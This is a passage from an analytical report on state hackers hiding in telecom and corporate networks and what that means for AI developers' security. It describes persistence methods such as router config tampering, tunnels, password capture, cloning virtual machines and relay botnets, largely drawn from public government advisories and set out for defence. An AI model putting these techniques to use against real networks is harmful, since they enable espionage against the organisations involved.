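|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 6% | 2% | under 1% |
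| 30% | 28% | 20% | 8% | 2% |
| 95% | 94% | 92% | 79% | 49% |

A weak search that finds nothing barely lowers the probability that an intruder is present. A second, independent search of the same quality that also finds nothing would lower it from 20% to 13%. But if the first search missed the intruder because the logs do not cover the machine he uses, a second search of the same logs will miss him too, and the probability will stay at 20%.

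The public has even less evidence, because a developer that finds an intruder may keep quiet about it. If half of them do, then 60 of the 120 developers that caught an intruder say nothing, and outsiders see 940 silent companies, 240 of which have had an intruder. Public silence then lowers the probability from 30% to about 26%. More than half may keep quiet, given that OpenAI chose not to announce the 2023 breach. Governments also have reasons to keep quiet, since disclosing an intrusion can reveal how they learned of it.

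A state could use stolen weights in secret, for hacking or research, and never release anything, so the absence of a similar Chinese model does not rule out theft. A security official at one lab reportedly told a colleague that China could not have stolen the lab's work because no Chinese model resembled it. The Harris brothers, who relayed the story to The Washington Times, were baffled that anyone expected a spy to publish what he had stolen.

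### The case for doubt

The security official's argument has a stronger version. In written testimony to the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party in April 2026, Chan judged that China's top models still lag behind American ones by several months or more. If Chinese spies were routinely taking weights, as Edouard Harris told The Washington Times, one might expect Chinese companies to see some of the benefit. Instead, those companies distill models through their public answers, which they would have little reason to do if they already had the weights. This is real evidence against routine theft that feeds Chinese industry, but much weaker evidence against a quiet foothold. An intelligence service may not share what it takes, and Chan also notes that Chinese labs are short of computing power, which would limit what they could do with a stolen model. Harris and Harris themselves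 describe a scenario in which China waits until an American lab is close to superintelligence before taking what it needs.

Many of those who warn of intruders also benefit from the alarm. Gladstone advises the government on the danger, and CrowdStrike sells protection against it. Ilia Kolochenko, who told ITPro that the 2023 breach was probably not the only one at OpenAI, runs a security company. This is a reason to discount their confidence but not to ignore them, because the people who know most about intrusions usually make their living from dealing with them. Developers, in contrast, have an incentive to play down intrusions, especially around a stock-market listing.

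A probability as low as 1% is hard to defend, because states plainly want to steal from these companies and the companies admit they could not stop a skilled state attacker. But nobody has published evidence that would justify 95%. For someone with no inside knowledge, the 30% in the example is a reasonable starting point, and so is 10% or 50%.

The best reason to choose a lower number is that the developers are young. A telephone carrier may run equipment it bought decades ago or inherited from companies it took over. Footholds last longest in such old machines, and OpenAI and Anthropic have had little time to accumulate them. Their youth offers less protection against an intruder who needs only a year or so, like the group behind SolarWinds. It also does not help with the older networks around them, which the developers cannot search or repair.

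## Intruders in network equipment: the Salt Typhoon case

Telephone carriers run many of those older networks. The best publicly documented state intruder in them is Salt Typhoon, Microsoft's name for a group of Chinese hackers who got into at least nine American carriers. The carriers have been trying to remove the group since 2024, with help from the FBI and private investigators. Their difficulties partly test premise 3, that finding and removing an intruder depends on things a better AI model does not supply.

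### What the group took and how it came to light

The main official account is *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI that agencies from twelve other countries also signed. It dates the operations to at least 2021 and links them to several Chinese companies that sell cyber services to China's army and Ministry of State Security. China denies involvement. The agencies avoid the name Salt Typhoon because security firms' labels only partly match the activity the agencies track. Dates and counts from different sources may therefore not refer to exactly the same intruders.

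The date when the group entered the American carriers is less clear. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *PRC cyber-espionage campaign penetrates US telecom infrastructure* reports that the group had access for at least eight months before late 2024. Jeff Simon, then chief security officer of T-Mobile US, told Cybersecurity Dive that the group had been inside other carriers for "perhaps years", though he knew this only from briefings and press reports.

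Estimates of the group's reach vary with what is counted. The figure of nine covers large American carriers, including AT&T, Verizon and Lumen. Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* cites a report that up to 80 telephone and internet companies were probably affected. The FBI has since counted at least 200 American companies, according to *Fast and Effective*, and an FBI official has estimated that the intrusions affected more than 80 countries.

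The intruders took bulk records of who phoned whom, mostly for people in and around Washington. In a limited number of cases they also sought the content of calls and texts. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that they spied on people including Donald Trump, JD Vance and members of Kamala Harris's staff. They also reached the systems carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps. CSIS's *Communications Networks Safety and Security*, testimony to a congressional committee, explains that the list of wiretap orders is valuable to China because it shows which Chinese agents the United States has detected.

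Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, went further than the FBI, saying that the group could record phone calls at will and track the locations of millions of Americans. She was describing what the access would have allowed, while the FBI's "limited number" refers to what the group seems to have done with it.

Researchers at Microsoft, not the carriers, discovered the intrusions after noticing unusual activity in 2024. IEEE ComSoc's *WSJ* (2024) relays the New York Times' view that the carriers might otherwise still not have known. The government then investigated in secret, and the press revealed the campaign in late September.

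### Old flaws and weak passwords

The agencies wrote in August 2025 that the group was having "considerable success" with publicly known flaws, and that they had not seen it use any zero-days. The flaws they listed were in Cisco routers, Palo Alto Networks firewalls and Ivanti's remote-access products, and the oldest dated from 2018. Early reports had credited the group with more advanced methods, including AI.

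According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Experts Agree U.S. Communications Networks Remain Vulnerable Following Salt Typhoon Hack*, investigators found routers with flaws for which patches had been available for seven years, equipment that nobody had updated in years, and weak passwords. The agencies mention devices whose username and password were both "cisco". In February 2026 Michael Machtinger, a senior cyber official at the FBI, said that foreign intelligence services sometimes use zero-days against well-defended systems, but that the bureau had not seen this in Salt Typhoon (CyberScoop's *FBI* (2026)).

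*US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reported that the government had also been warned four years earlier that weaknesses in the national telephone networks had created a "perilous" situation. The warning came in a cyber agency's report that the government withheld, according to iTnews' *US was warned of telecom security risks years before Salt Typhoon*. By the time of the warning, the group had probably been at work for about a year.

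An AI model that discovers unknown flaws would have closed none of the entry routes on the agencies' list, because all of them were already known. It might have helped the carriers find their unpatched routers and test the updates, but they could have done that without AI at any time in those seven years. Publicity did not change much either. The security firm Censys counted more than 200,000 devices that were reachable from the internet and belonged to four types the group was known or thought to have exploited. CyberScoop's *A house full of open windows* reports that the number had fallen by only 25% in the six months after October 2024. Not all of those devices were vulnerable.

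### How access persisted in routers

Routers, firewalls and remote-access gateways are *edge devices*, which sit between a network and the outside. A router passes traffic from one network to another according to its configuration, the written instructions for who may log in, which addresses may connect, and where each kind of traffic should go. Anyone who can edit the configuration controls the router without installing malware. Saved edits survive restarts and patches, as does an intruder's account on a gateway.

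The simplest edit is to add an account. On one type of Cisco router, the intruders used a flaw in the web interface to give themselves administrator accounts. On another, they turned on a login service that is normally off, used it to reach the underlying operating system, and created a user there with full rights.

The intruders also changed the lists of addresses from which routers would accept connections, adding their own addresses. They often named the new list "access-list 20", or used 50 or 10 if the owner already had a list 20. An engineer would have had little reason to question such an ordinary name. The intruders also opened remote-login services on unusual port numbers, which monitoring tools can miss if they watch only the standard ones.

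The intruders also set up tunnels. A tunnel wraps one stream of traffic inside another, so that two distant machines can communicate as if a private cable joined them. Carriers use many tunnels for legitimate purposes, and the intruders apparently chose types that would fit in with those the carrier already had. Traffic that came through a tunnel could appear in the logs under a local address, as if someone inside the company had sent it.

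Carriers connect their networks directly to each other and to large customers, and each side tends to trust what arrives over these links. The group used them to move from one company's routers to another's. The agencies add that the group may break into edge devices regardless of who owns them, because a company of no interest to Chinese intelligence can still provide a route into one that is of interest. A carrier could therefore remove the intruders completely from its own network and still let them back in through a connected one.

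Finally, the intruders used the routers to collect passwords. When an administrator logs in to a carrier's router, the router usually checks the password with a central server. The intruders recorded that traffic with the router's own recording function. In at least one case, the key for decrypting it was stored in the router's configuration in an encoding that is easy to reverse. Deleting every false account and every tunnel would still have left the intruders with the passwords of real administrators.

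### Why routers make good hiding places

A company can install security software on its laptops because their operating systems accept programs from other companies. Most routers run the manufacturer's own system, which generally does not accept outside programs, so the owner sees only what the manufacturer built the router to show. Carriers are also reluctant to experiment on routers that handle their customers' calls.

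Routers keep poor records as well. They have little storage and overwrite old log entries, which are then lost unless the owner has set the router to send copies to a central server. They rarely keep the traffic itself, because there is too much of it to store. The intruders made this worse by deleting logs, switching logging off and stopping the copies from reaching the central server. On some Cisco devices, they worked inside a small, separate Linux environment that owners seldom monitor. The agencies tell defenders not to rely on those devices' own logs alone.

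Most of the agencies' advice on hunting for the group is simple. They advise defenders to collect every router's configuration and compare it with the last approved version. They also recommend checking that the router's software matches the manufacturer's copy, and looking for logins from one router to another, which are rare in normal administration. An ordinary script could do most of this. But comparing configurations requires a reliable record of what each one should contain, and a carrier may well not have one.

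CyberScoop describes decades in which carriers bought their rivals and took over their equipment, until one company might run everything from copper wire to 5G. Each purchase brought in routers that someone else had configured, perhaps without recording why. An unexplained tunnel in such a network could therefore be an intruder's or an old legitimate link, such as one set up between two billing offices in 1998.

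A thorough search of even one carrier would probably mean examining tens of thousands of machines. The intruders might also learn of the search. The agencies found that the intruders often break into mail servers and administrators' accounts to see whether anyone has noticed them. Removing only part of their access can alert them before defenders find the rest, so the agencies recommend removing all of it at once.

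AI could do much of the work in such a search, but it could not recover logs that a router never sent, and it has no authority to search another organisation's network.

### Two years of statements about removal

In early December 2024, about six months after the investigation began, American officials confirmed that the intruders were still inside the carriers' networks. They did not know the full extent of the intrusions and could not say when the group would be gone. According to Axios, the government issued guidance the same day that advised carriers to keep logs, inventory their devices and change default passwords, which suggests that some carriers were not already doing so. Later that month AT&T said it was "monitoring and remediating" its networks (Fortune (2024)).

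Official statements became calmer during 2025, when the FBI described the intruders as "largely contained" and dormant. Several carriers said publicly that they had removed or contained the group. Experts who spoke to CyberScoop considered those statements legalistic and, at best, true only at a single point in time. Silas Cutler, a researcher at Censys, said he could not be confident that the group was gone because he had too few specific traces to search for.

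In June 2025 Cantwell asked the chief executives of AT&T and Verizon for documents to prove that they had fixed the weaknesses. By December, according to her committee, neither company had provided any. Cantwell was criticising the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) at the time for repealing security rules it had introduced after the intrusions, so she had a political reason to press the point. The companies may also have had legal reasons for withholding the documents. Still, a carrier with good evidence that it had completely removed the intruders would have gained a lot by showing that evidence to a few senators in private.

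Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee and a former telecoms investor, has access to secret assessments. On 12 December 2025 he told reporters that these assessments conflicted. He said some parts of the government thought the intruders were out, but "they have not shown us", and he believed the intruders were still inside (Washington Examiner's *Mark Warner concerned remnants of Chinese Salt Typhoon hack ‘still inside’ government* (2025)).

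Salt Typhoon remained active. IBTimes UK's *China Hack Targets US Congress Emails, Raising Fresh Fears Over Lawmakers' Security* relays a Financial Times report that the group had broken into the email of staff on several House committees, including the one on China. In February 2026 Machtinger said the threat from Chinese intelligence in general was "still very, very much ongoing", though this does not establish that any particular carrier still had an intruder. He also said that the companies that had worked with the government early had done best at limiting the damage.

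### Contained, dormant and evicted

The FBI's terms, "contained" and "dormant," can both describe an intruder who has not been evicted. Suppose an intruder has a secret administrator account on a carrier's router. If engineers block every login to that router from outside its building, they have contained him, but the account still exists. If he stops logging in, he is dormant and can start again whenever he likes.

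The FBI described the group as contained and dormant. The carriers were responsible for the containment, but the intruders themselves chose to be dormant. An intelligence service has good reason to go quiet for a while after its operation has been widely reported.

An evicted intruder and a dormant one also look alike in the records, because neither sends anything out. Warner said some officials had reported no "recent evidence of exfiltrating information". That report could be true whether the group had left or was waiting, so two agencies could read the same records and reach opposite conclusions in good faith.

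A carrier would need to know how the intruders got in, which devices they touched and which passwords they could have seen to show that it had evicted the group. The August 2025 advisory suggests that this knowledge was scarce, since the agencies called the group's methods of getting in "a critical information gap" and asked victims to share what they knew. The carriers' claims may be true, but after two years no outsider can check them. The safest reading of the record is that at least some carriers contained the group but could not prove that they had evicted it.

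### Equipment that Chinese carriers kept

*Stranger Pings*, an August 2026 report by the House Select Committee on China, concerns a kind of access that needed no hacking. Between 2019 and 2022 the FCC, citing national security, denied or revoked the licences that three Chinese state-owned carriers, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, needed to offer certain telephone services in the United States. The report found that these decisions restricted only what the companies could sell and left their equipment, their space in data centres and their links to other networks in place.

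The committee obtained company records by subpoena and interviewed eight employees under oath. Defense One's *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* reports that China Telecom's American subsidiary had equipment at ten sites in seven metropolitan areas, and that about a quarter of its transmission hardware came from Huawei, which the FCC regards as a security risk. China Mobile's records listed 39 connection points in 27 buildings. China Telecom's subsidiary kept no records of its own traffic flows, so its staff could not tell whether the parent company had changed the routes that ran through American equipment.

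The committee's evidence connecting this presence with Salt Typhoon is weaker. The committee took 58 groups of internet addresses that CISA had linked to the hackers' servers and checked which networks the routes to them passed through on four days in September 2024. China Mobile's international network appeared at least 192 times. Routes to many servers pass through a large international carrier, whether or not hackers use those servers, so the number means little without a comparison. The committee did not claim that the routes proved the company's involvement, or that its American staff knew of the campaign.

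The finding about the equipment is better supported. Like a patch, the FCC's action closed a way in, in this case a legal one, but left in place the equipment that had already come through it. Removing that equipment would be expensive. Marc Rogers, a telecoms security expert who agreed with much of the report, compared replacing the equipment across carriers' networks to "bulldozing an entire city". The Chinese embassy told Defense One that Washington was stretching the idea of national security to go after Chinese companies.

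### T-Mobile and the cable

T-Mobile US began looking for Salt Typhoon in the summer of 2024, when it first received intelligence about the group's methods, and found nothing for months. That autumn, its engineers saw someone running commands on a few of its routers to map the network. Jeff Simon, the company's chief security officer, said the commands were not "inherently malicious", but other investigators had linked similar ones to Salt Typhoon. The intruders had been active for less than ten days.

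The company traced them to a router at another carrier, whose landline network carried some of the company's traffic. One night in November, Simon and three colleagues drove to a data centre near the company's headquarters in Washington State, found the system and cut the cable connecting it to the outside with scissors, according to OODA Loop's *T-Mobile Cyber Staff Chopped Cable After Finding Chinese Hack*.

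Nearly all of this comes from T-Mobile, which has a commercial interest in its network appearing secure. Simon (2024), in *An Update on Recent Cyberattacks Targeting the US Wireless Companies*, wrote that the attackers had not reached any sensitive customer data and that he could not say for certain who they were. By 2026 the company attributed the attack to Salt Typhoon and said the attackers had posed as a trusted router at the edge of its network. TeleSemana's *T-Mobile revela cómo contuvo a Salt Typhoon mientras los intentos de intrusión* (2026) notes that T-Mobile has published too little technical detail for outsiders to check how far the attackers got.

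Simon gave much of the credit to T-Mobile's network, which is newer than those of other carriers, lies entirely within the United States and includes very little landline equipment. If the account is right, that must have helped, but it can't be the whole explanation. T-Mobile acknowledged eight data breaches between 2018 and early 2023, and Cybersecurity Dive told Simon that much of the new network was already in place for the latest of them. Newer equipment also has flaws. Researchers at the University of Florida found more than a hundred exploitable flaws in common software for 4G and 5G networks, and one of the researchers, Nathaniel Bennett, wrote most of the patches.

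The company had improved its own security more recently. Staff now logged in with physical security keys, so a stolen password was of little use. The network had layers, and the attackers were still looking for a way out of the first one when the engineers noticed them. The company also had detailed logs of the whole period, which outside investigators also read. Simon said that at carriers where intruders had been present for years, it was very hard to discover how they had first got in, and so to be confident that they had gone.

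Defenders are more likely to find every tampered router if they discover the intrusion early, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose an inspection recognises a tampered router 95% of the time, and each inspection succeeds or fails independently. If the intruders have tampered with 3 routers, the chance of finding all of them is 0.95³, or about 86%. If they have had years to work and have tampered with 50, the chance is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. To have an 86% chance of finding all 50, each inspection would have to recognise a tampered router about 99.7% of the time.

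T-Mobile was also lucky in its timing. When the intruders arrived, it had known for months which commands to look for, partly from the intrusions at the carriers the group entered first. Those carriers had no such warning. T-Mobile's experience is good evidence that a prepared defender can catch a state intruder within days. But T-Mobile never had to remove an intruder that had been inside for years, so its experience does not show that anyone can.

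T-Mobile could cut the connection because it could operate without it. The other carrier, which T-Mobile believed might still be compromised, could not remove any intruders from its own network by cutting a connection.

### How far an AI developer resembles a carrier

An AI developer needs edge devices like any other company and buys them from much the same manufacturers. Almost any large firm could own the products on the agencies' list of exploited equipment. A defender's AI lead does help prevent new break-ins on these devices, as Palo Alto Networks' unusually large batch of patches showed.

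AI developers also have trusted links to other companies. They rent much of their computing power from cloud companies, and the connections between the two have to carry enormous amounts of data with little friction. T-Mobile's attackers came in through that sort of connection, without using any software flaw. A developer might find it much harder than T-Mobile did to disconnect, since its models may be running on the cloud company's machines.

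The carriers' case applies most directly to the developer's surroundings, because its staff use the same phone companies as everyone else. An intruder at a carrier could learn whom a researcher calls and read any login codes sent by text message. According to the committee, China Mobile's connection points also linked the company to the private networks of large American technology companies. Encryption protects most of what a developer sends over such lines, so the risk is mainly to people and passwords, and much less to the model weights.

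The comparison with the carriers is weaker inside an AI developer's own network, because the developers are much younger. A router at OpenAI or Anthropic is unlikely to have gone seven years without a patch, and someone who works there can probably say what it is for, which makes it practical to compare configurations. The developers also don't have to keep a wiretapping system. The data the intruders wanted from the carriers passed through the routers, whereas model weights sit in storage. An intruder who controlled one of a developer's routers could return to it later and try to collect passwords, but would still need to get from there to the weights.

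An AI developer also has more reason than the carriers to pay for a thorough search, because its weights are its own most valuable asset. Most of the data that the carriers lost belonged to other people, and the FCC repealed its new security rules a year after the intrusions became public. Laura Galante, who led the government's cyber intelligence centre until January 2025, told CyberScoop that if 50 Chinese spies had been sitting in a carrier's offices, somebody would have walked them out. The carriers' record therefore probably makes eviction look harder than it would be for a determined developer searching its own network, but it is a fair guide to eviction from the networks that the developer depends on and cannot search.

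## How intruders stay unseen for years

Routers are good hiding places partly because their owners can barely inspect them. But state groups have also stayed hidden for years in ordinary company networks, where defenders have much better tools. Some use software already on the network, so little of what they do looks suspicious. Others stay on machines that nobody monitors. Many also remain longer than the logs are kept, so the records of their early activity are gone, and this is the problem a better AI model can do least about.

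### Working with the network's own tools

*Living off the land* means using a system's own administrative tools instead of malware. The intruder best known for this is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group that has broken into American water, power, transport and communications companies. In February 2024, the CISA, NSA and FBI advisory *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure* reported signs that the group had kept its access to some networks for at least five years. The agencies believe it wants to be able to disrupt these services in a crisis or a war. China denies involvement.

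The advisory describes a typical intrusion. The group first studies the organisation, including the people who run its network and how they normally work. It gets in through a flaw in a firewall or remote-access gateway, obtains an administrator's password, and from then on signs in the way staff do. Its main target is the server that checks everyone's passwords. That server locks its password file while it is running, so the intruders use programs that come with Windows to make a backup copy of the whole disk and take the file from the copy. They crack the scrambled passwords later on their own computers, where the victim cannot see them.

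After that they do very little except return for fresh passwords. In one network they probably took the password file from three servers over four years, and in another they took it twice in nine months.

Antivirus software looks for code that should not be there, and Volt Typhoon rarely leaves any. The group runs Microsoft's own programs from real administrators' accounts, and in some cases it may have kept to office hours. A defender therefore has to judge whether an administrator had a reason to run a particular command on a particular day.

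Suppose a company's administrators run a million commands a year and an intruder runs ten. A filter that flags 99% of the intruder's commands and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else's will raise about 10,000 alarms a year, of which about ten are real. People who find nothing in the first few hundred will probably start to skim the rest. An AI model that checks every alarm in context could help a great deal if the logs exist.

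Volt Typhoon broke into a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, in February 2023, and the utility noticed shortly before Thanksgiving, about 300 days later, according to WaterISAC's *Dragos Case Study of Volt Typhoon’s Breach* (2025). MITRE's *Security Tech That Can Make a Difference During an Attack* adds that the intruders had used a firewall flaw that was already a year old. They did not reach the systems that control power and water, because the utility had separated those from its office network.

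A second Chinese group, which Google calls UNC6508, collected emails through a mail setting that many organisations use to copy certain messages automatically to a compliance officer. After stealing passwords with custom malware, the group created a rule that forwarded any email containing one of nearly 150 search terms to a Gmail account. The rule kept working even when the intruders were not connected. The subjects they sought included artificial intelligence, military strategy, unmanned vehicles and medical research (Vicens, *Chinese-linked hackers targeted U.S., Canadian research facilities for a year, Google says*).

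The victims whose fields Google described were academic, medical and military research institutions, so the case shows an interest in AI research but not an intrusion at an AI developer. The group was active at one medical research university for about 26 months, from September 2023 until its discovery in November 2025, according to CyberScoop's *Google exposes China espionage group that’s been lurking in networks undetected*. In Google's own report, *Public and Private Medical Community Targeted by China-Nexus Threat Actor*, Whitsell, McGuiness and Umair (2026) say only that the group went undetected for over a year.

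### Machines that nobody monitors

Most routers cannot run security software, and neither can many other machines, including firewalls, storage systems and systems that manage virtual machines (simulated computers, many of which share one physical machine). Intruders install a backdoor called BRICKSTORM on such systems. Google's investigators at Mandiant had been handling these cases since March 2025. In *Another BRICKSTORM* (2025), Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues at Google reported that intruders who used the backdoor stayed undetected for 393 days on average. They suspect that the intruders have ties to China.

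The victims were mostly law firms, technology companies, outsourcing firms and companies that run software for their customers over the internet. Such companies are much more like an AI developer or its suppliers than a water utility is. In several cases the intruders downloaded source code from the victim's internal code repository. Google also thought the intruders could use their access to a service provider to get into the networks of that provider's customers.

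The intruders avoided monitored machines when they stole passwords. They typically started on an unmonitored appliance, where they probably captured passwords for the system that manages the virtual machines. They used that system to clone the server that held the company's passwords. The clone included the server's security software, but the software never ran because the intruders never switched the clone on. They read the files directly from the clone's disk, then deleted the clone. In one example Google published, the whole operation took less than half an hour.

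The management system did log the cloning, but companies often leave such systems out of their central logging, and nobody was checking. Companies can therefore partly fix this cause of long dwell times. Yoder and colleagues advise them to start by listing their appliances, including any they meant to retire but forgot. An appliance should contact almost nothing on the internet except its manufacturer, so unexplained traffic from one should stand out in the firewall's logs even if the appliance keeps no logs of its own.

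The intruders also planned for discovery. They usually worked through one backdoor and kept access to two or more other appliances in reserve. After one victim began investigating, they installed a new copy of BRICKSTORM and set it to stay inactive until a date months away. The investigators never saw the same domain name or the same copy of the malware at two victims, so signs of intrusion found at one victim were of little use to the next.

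### Logs that no longer exist

Suppose an intruder gets into a company's network, and an engineer finds his backdoor 400 days later. The company keeps its logs for 90 days, so by then it has deleted the record of the break-in and everything else it logged during the first 310 days of the intrusion.

Investigators may learn from the remaining 90 days of logs that the intruder connects every Tuesday night. But no analyst or AI model can determine from those logs which flaw or password let him in, or which machines he visited in the first weeks, when he was probably setting up his other footholds.

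Mandiant met this problem repeatedly. In many BRICKSTORM cases the intruders had stayed for longer than the victim kept its logs, and investigators struggled throughout to find out how they had got in. Some rough mathematics gives an idea of how long a company would have to keep its logs. If the lengths of stay follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 393 days, which is only an assumption, then the chance that a stay outlasts L days of logs is

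P(entry lost) = e^(−L/393)

If a company keeps logs for 90 days, there is about an 80% chance that they no longer cover the intruder's entry. If it keeps them for a full year, the chance is about 40%. To have a record of the entry in nine cases out of ten, the company would need to keep logs for about 905 days, or two and a half years.

A frontier developer can surely afford to store its logs, but deciding to keep them does not recover those already deleted. If the company in the example decides on 1 December to stop deleting logs, its record will still begin on 2 September 2026. Gaining access to a much stronger model does not solve this problem, because the model can search only the logs the developer chose to keep before the model was built.

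Short log retention also hides intruders who seldom connect. If a group comes back for passwords once every nine months, 90 days of logs have only about a one-in-three chance of including a visit. If they don't include one, even the best searcher will find nothing in them.

Intruders also delete records. Volt Typhoon removed selected entries from victims' logs, which is harder to notice than erasing the whole log. Copies on a separate server would normally survive.

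Other evidence sometimes lasts longer than the main logs. Yoder and colleagues write that Windows servers keep a separate list of who has tried to log in, which often goes back much further. In several cases, investigators found BRICKSTORM in old backups after the intruders had removed it from the machine itself. A model could make searching backups much faster. But a company that kept neither logs nor backups from the time of the break-in may never learn how it happened.

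### Volt Typhoon's relay machines

A login to an American water company from an address in China would attract attention. Volt Typhoon therefore sends its traffic through other people's devices, mostly home and small-office routers, so that it seems to come from an ordinary location. The first such network that researchers exposed was the KV-botnet, which included thousands of devices. American authorities disrupted it in January 2024.

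The disruption had mixed results. Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the carrier Lumen, found in *Expanded JDY IoT and SOHO botnet enables rapid vulnerability exploitation* (June 2026) that the part of the botnet that carried the intruders' data had largely stopped working. A sister network called JDY, which scans the internet for vulnerable equipment, had survived and grown from about 650 devices in January 2024 to more than 1,500. The group also set up new servers soon after the disruption, though Axios' *China's Volt Typhoon shows signs of returning* (2024) reports, citing a security firm, that no traffic passed through them until September 2024. If those servers had been the group's only route, the disruption would have delayed it by about eight months.

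In October 2026 Black Lotus Labs described another route, a system it calls Silent Train. Volt Typhoon had used it since late 2023, before the authorities acted, and relied on it more heavily afterwards. Kapko (2026) reported in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* that the group links several hacked devices into a chain and can build a new chain in less than two minutes. Zetter (2026) wrote in *Silent Train* that the group uses each chain for one entry to one target and then discards it. Sessions last about four hours on average, and the intruders often erase their traces before the victim notices. Mike Horka, who led the research, told Kapko that the system is hard to disrupt "because there isn't one network to take down".

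Black Lotus Labs has warned hundreds of victims, including telephone companies, defence contractors, universities and IT firms, and does not consider its count complete. Horka told Zetter that the intruders had taken military documents and passwords that could give them long-term access.

Even a takedown that destroyed every relay would not have removed the group from its victims' networks. Suppose an intruder has an administrator's password for a water company and connects through a hacked router at a dentist's office. If the FBI cleans that router, the password still works, and the intruder can sign in through another hacked router. The FBI can clean the dentist's router without the water company learning about the intruder.

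Some hackers also run relays as a business. FBI, NSA and CNMF's *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes hackers at a Nanjing company who run a relay network and a system that scans for vulnerable targets. The company works with units of China's Ministry of State Security, and the hackers have traded access to victims' networks. They have kept the results of nearly a decade of scanning, so they can pick out targets quickly when a new flaw appears.

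QTFY dates from 2018. Many of the attempts the agencies list since then failed, but others worked, including a campaign in May 2024 that took data from more than 300 organisations. The agencies do not say how long QTFY stayed inside any of its victims, and we can't infer that from the company's age.

The US Justice Department disrupted QTFY's scanning and relay systems around the start of September 2026. Uren (2026), in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting*, supports such action, although he expects China to persist. Black Lotus Labs' *The infrastructure quartermaster* gives a good reason for it: several groups may depend on the same supplier, so one takedown could weaken all of them. The NSA (2026) has warned that the operators update their networks in response. Takedowns are probably worth the effort as a way to make attacks slower and more expensive, but defenders still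 need to search each victim's systems.

### What dwell-time figures leave out

Averages of how long intruders stay count only those who have been found, so they leave out the best hidden ones, who probably stay longest. Rob Lee, chief executive of the security firm Dragos, said in The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities* that Volt Typhoon has compromised sites that "we will never find". He thought that several of the largest electricity companies could find and remove the group, but that many water utilities never would. Lee's company sells help with finding and removing intruders, but Google's researchers reached a similar view of another group, UNC6508, telling CyberScoop that the known victims are probably only a fraction of the total.

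Ransomware also biases dwell-time figures downward. Criminals who encrypt a company's files reveal themselves within days or weeks because they want to be paid. Statistics that count them together with spies make intruders in general look easy to find.

Annual reports can count only the intrusions that someone has discovered, so their figures can understate how long spies stay inside. In a hypothetical set of 100 intrusions, 60 are by criminals who demand a ransom after six days. Another 30 are by spies whom defenders find after 400 days, and the last 10 are by spies who have been inside for 1,500 days without anyone knowing. A report can count only the first 90, which gives an average of 137 days and a median of six. The average is 400 days for the spies that defenders found and 675 days so far for all 40 spies, and the second figure rises each day that the last 10 remain inside.

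Recent intrusions add to the problem, because one that began in 2024 cannot be recorded as a five-year stay until 2029. In September 2025 Google expected companies to keep finding traces of BRICKSTORM for at least another two years, according to Gizmodo's *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years*. Some of those intrusions may well turn out to have lasted longer than 393 days.

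On the other hand, the BRICKSTORM average may overstate a typical stay, because a company that searches its network once is more likely to catch an intruder who stays for two years than one who leaves after a week. Long stays also make news. A long stay is not inevitable, since T-Mobile found its intruders in under ten days.

The table compares the known cases with a capability lead of 200 days.

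| Intruder | Time undetected | What the figure covers | Compared with a 200-day lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volt Typhoon | At least five years | Some victims' networks | At least 9 times as long |
| Volt Typhoon in Littleton | About 300 days | One small utility | 1.5 times |
| UNC6508 | About 26 months | One university | 4 times |
| BRICKSTORM intruders | 393 days | Average of Mandiant's cases | Twice |
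| QTFY | Unknown | No published figure | Unknown |

If an intruder got in on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and stayed hidden for the BRICKSTORM average, defenders would find them on 5 May 2027. The lead that began with that model would have ended about six months earlier, though later models may have opened new ones. But Mythos Preview did not yet exist when defenders found the intruders whose dwell times are in the table, so those times show how long intruders lasted against people and older tools. A stronger model could shorten such stays wherever the evidence survives.

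## Stolen credentials, signing keys and recruited insiders

Volt Typhoon kept returning for fresh passwords because it relied on ordinary logins. Signing in with a real password requires no flaw in any program, since a server that accepts a correct password is working as designed. A model that searches code for flaws will therefore find none behind these logins, however capable it is.

In March 2026, an attacker compromised Trivy, a free program that scans software for known vulnerabilities. The attacker had stolen the credentials that Trivy's team used to publish new versions, and used them to release one that contained malware. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* points out that the attacker exploited no bug in Trivy's code. A vulnerability scanner that examined the malicious version would have had no basis for flagging it.

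### Four kinds of credential

A credential is anything that proves to a computer that someone is allowed in, such as a password. When a researcher signs in with her password, the service gives her browser a *session token*, a string of characters that the browser sends with every later request so that she doesn't have to sign in again. Anyone who copies the token can act as her without her password or phone. The copied token may still work until it expires, even if she changes her password.

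Programs need credentials too. A program that fetches training data every night cannot approve a login on a phone, so engineers give it a long random string, such as an API key. These secrets often have no expiry date, and they don't belong to an individual user who might notice an unfamiliar login.

The most powerful kind of stolen credential is the *signing key*. Large organisations usually have one central login server that issues tokens for many services. The server signs each token with a private key, and each service checks the signature before accepting the token. Someone who copies that key can use his own computer to create tokens for any user. The login server isn't involved, so its logs contain no record of these tokens. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), draft guidance for American federal agencies, says that a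 stolen signing key gives attackers "virtually unfettered access" to the connected systems.

A software patch cancels none of the four.

| Credential | What cancels it | What can leave it working |
|---|---|---|
| Password | Somebody changes it | Any repair to the software |
| Session token | It expires, or the service ends the session | A new password |
| Machine secret | The service that issued it revokes it | New passwords for the whole staff |
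| Signing key | Every service stops trusting it | New passwords, a second login step, or ending single sessions |

Expiry dates on tokens and signing keys can end an intruder's access before anyone knows he is there. Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend that tokens last no more than an hour. They would let a cloud company use a signing key for at most 30 days if many customers share it, or three months if it serves only one. In the earlier model of footholds, short lifetimes raise the removal rate without any need for detection. They do not help if the intruder can steal each new key as easily as he stole the last one.

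### A Microsoft key from 2016

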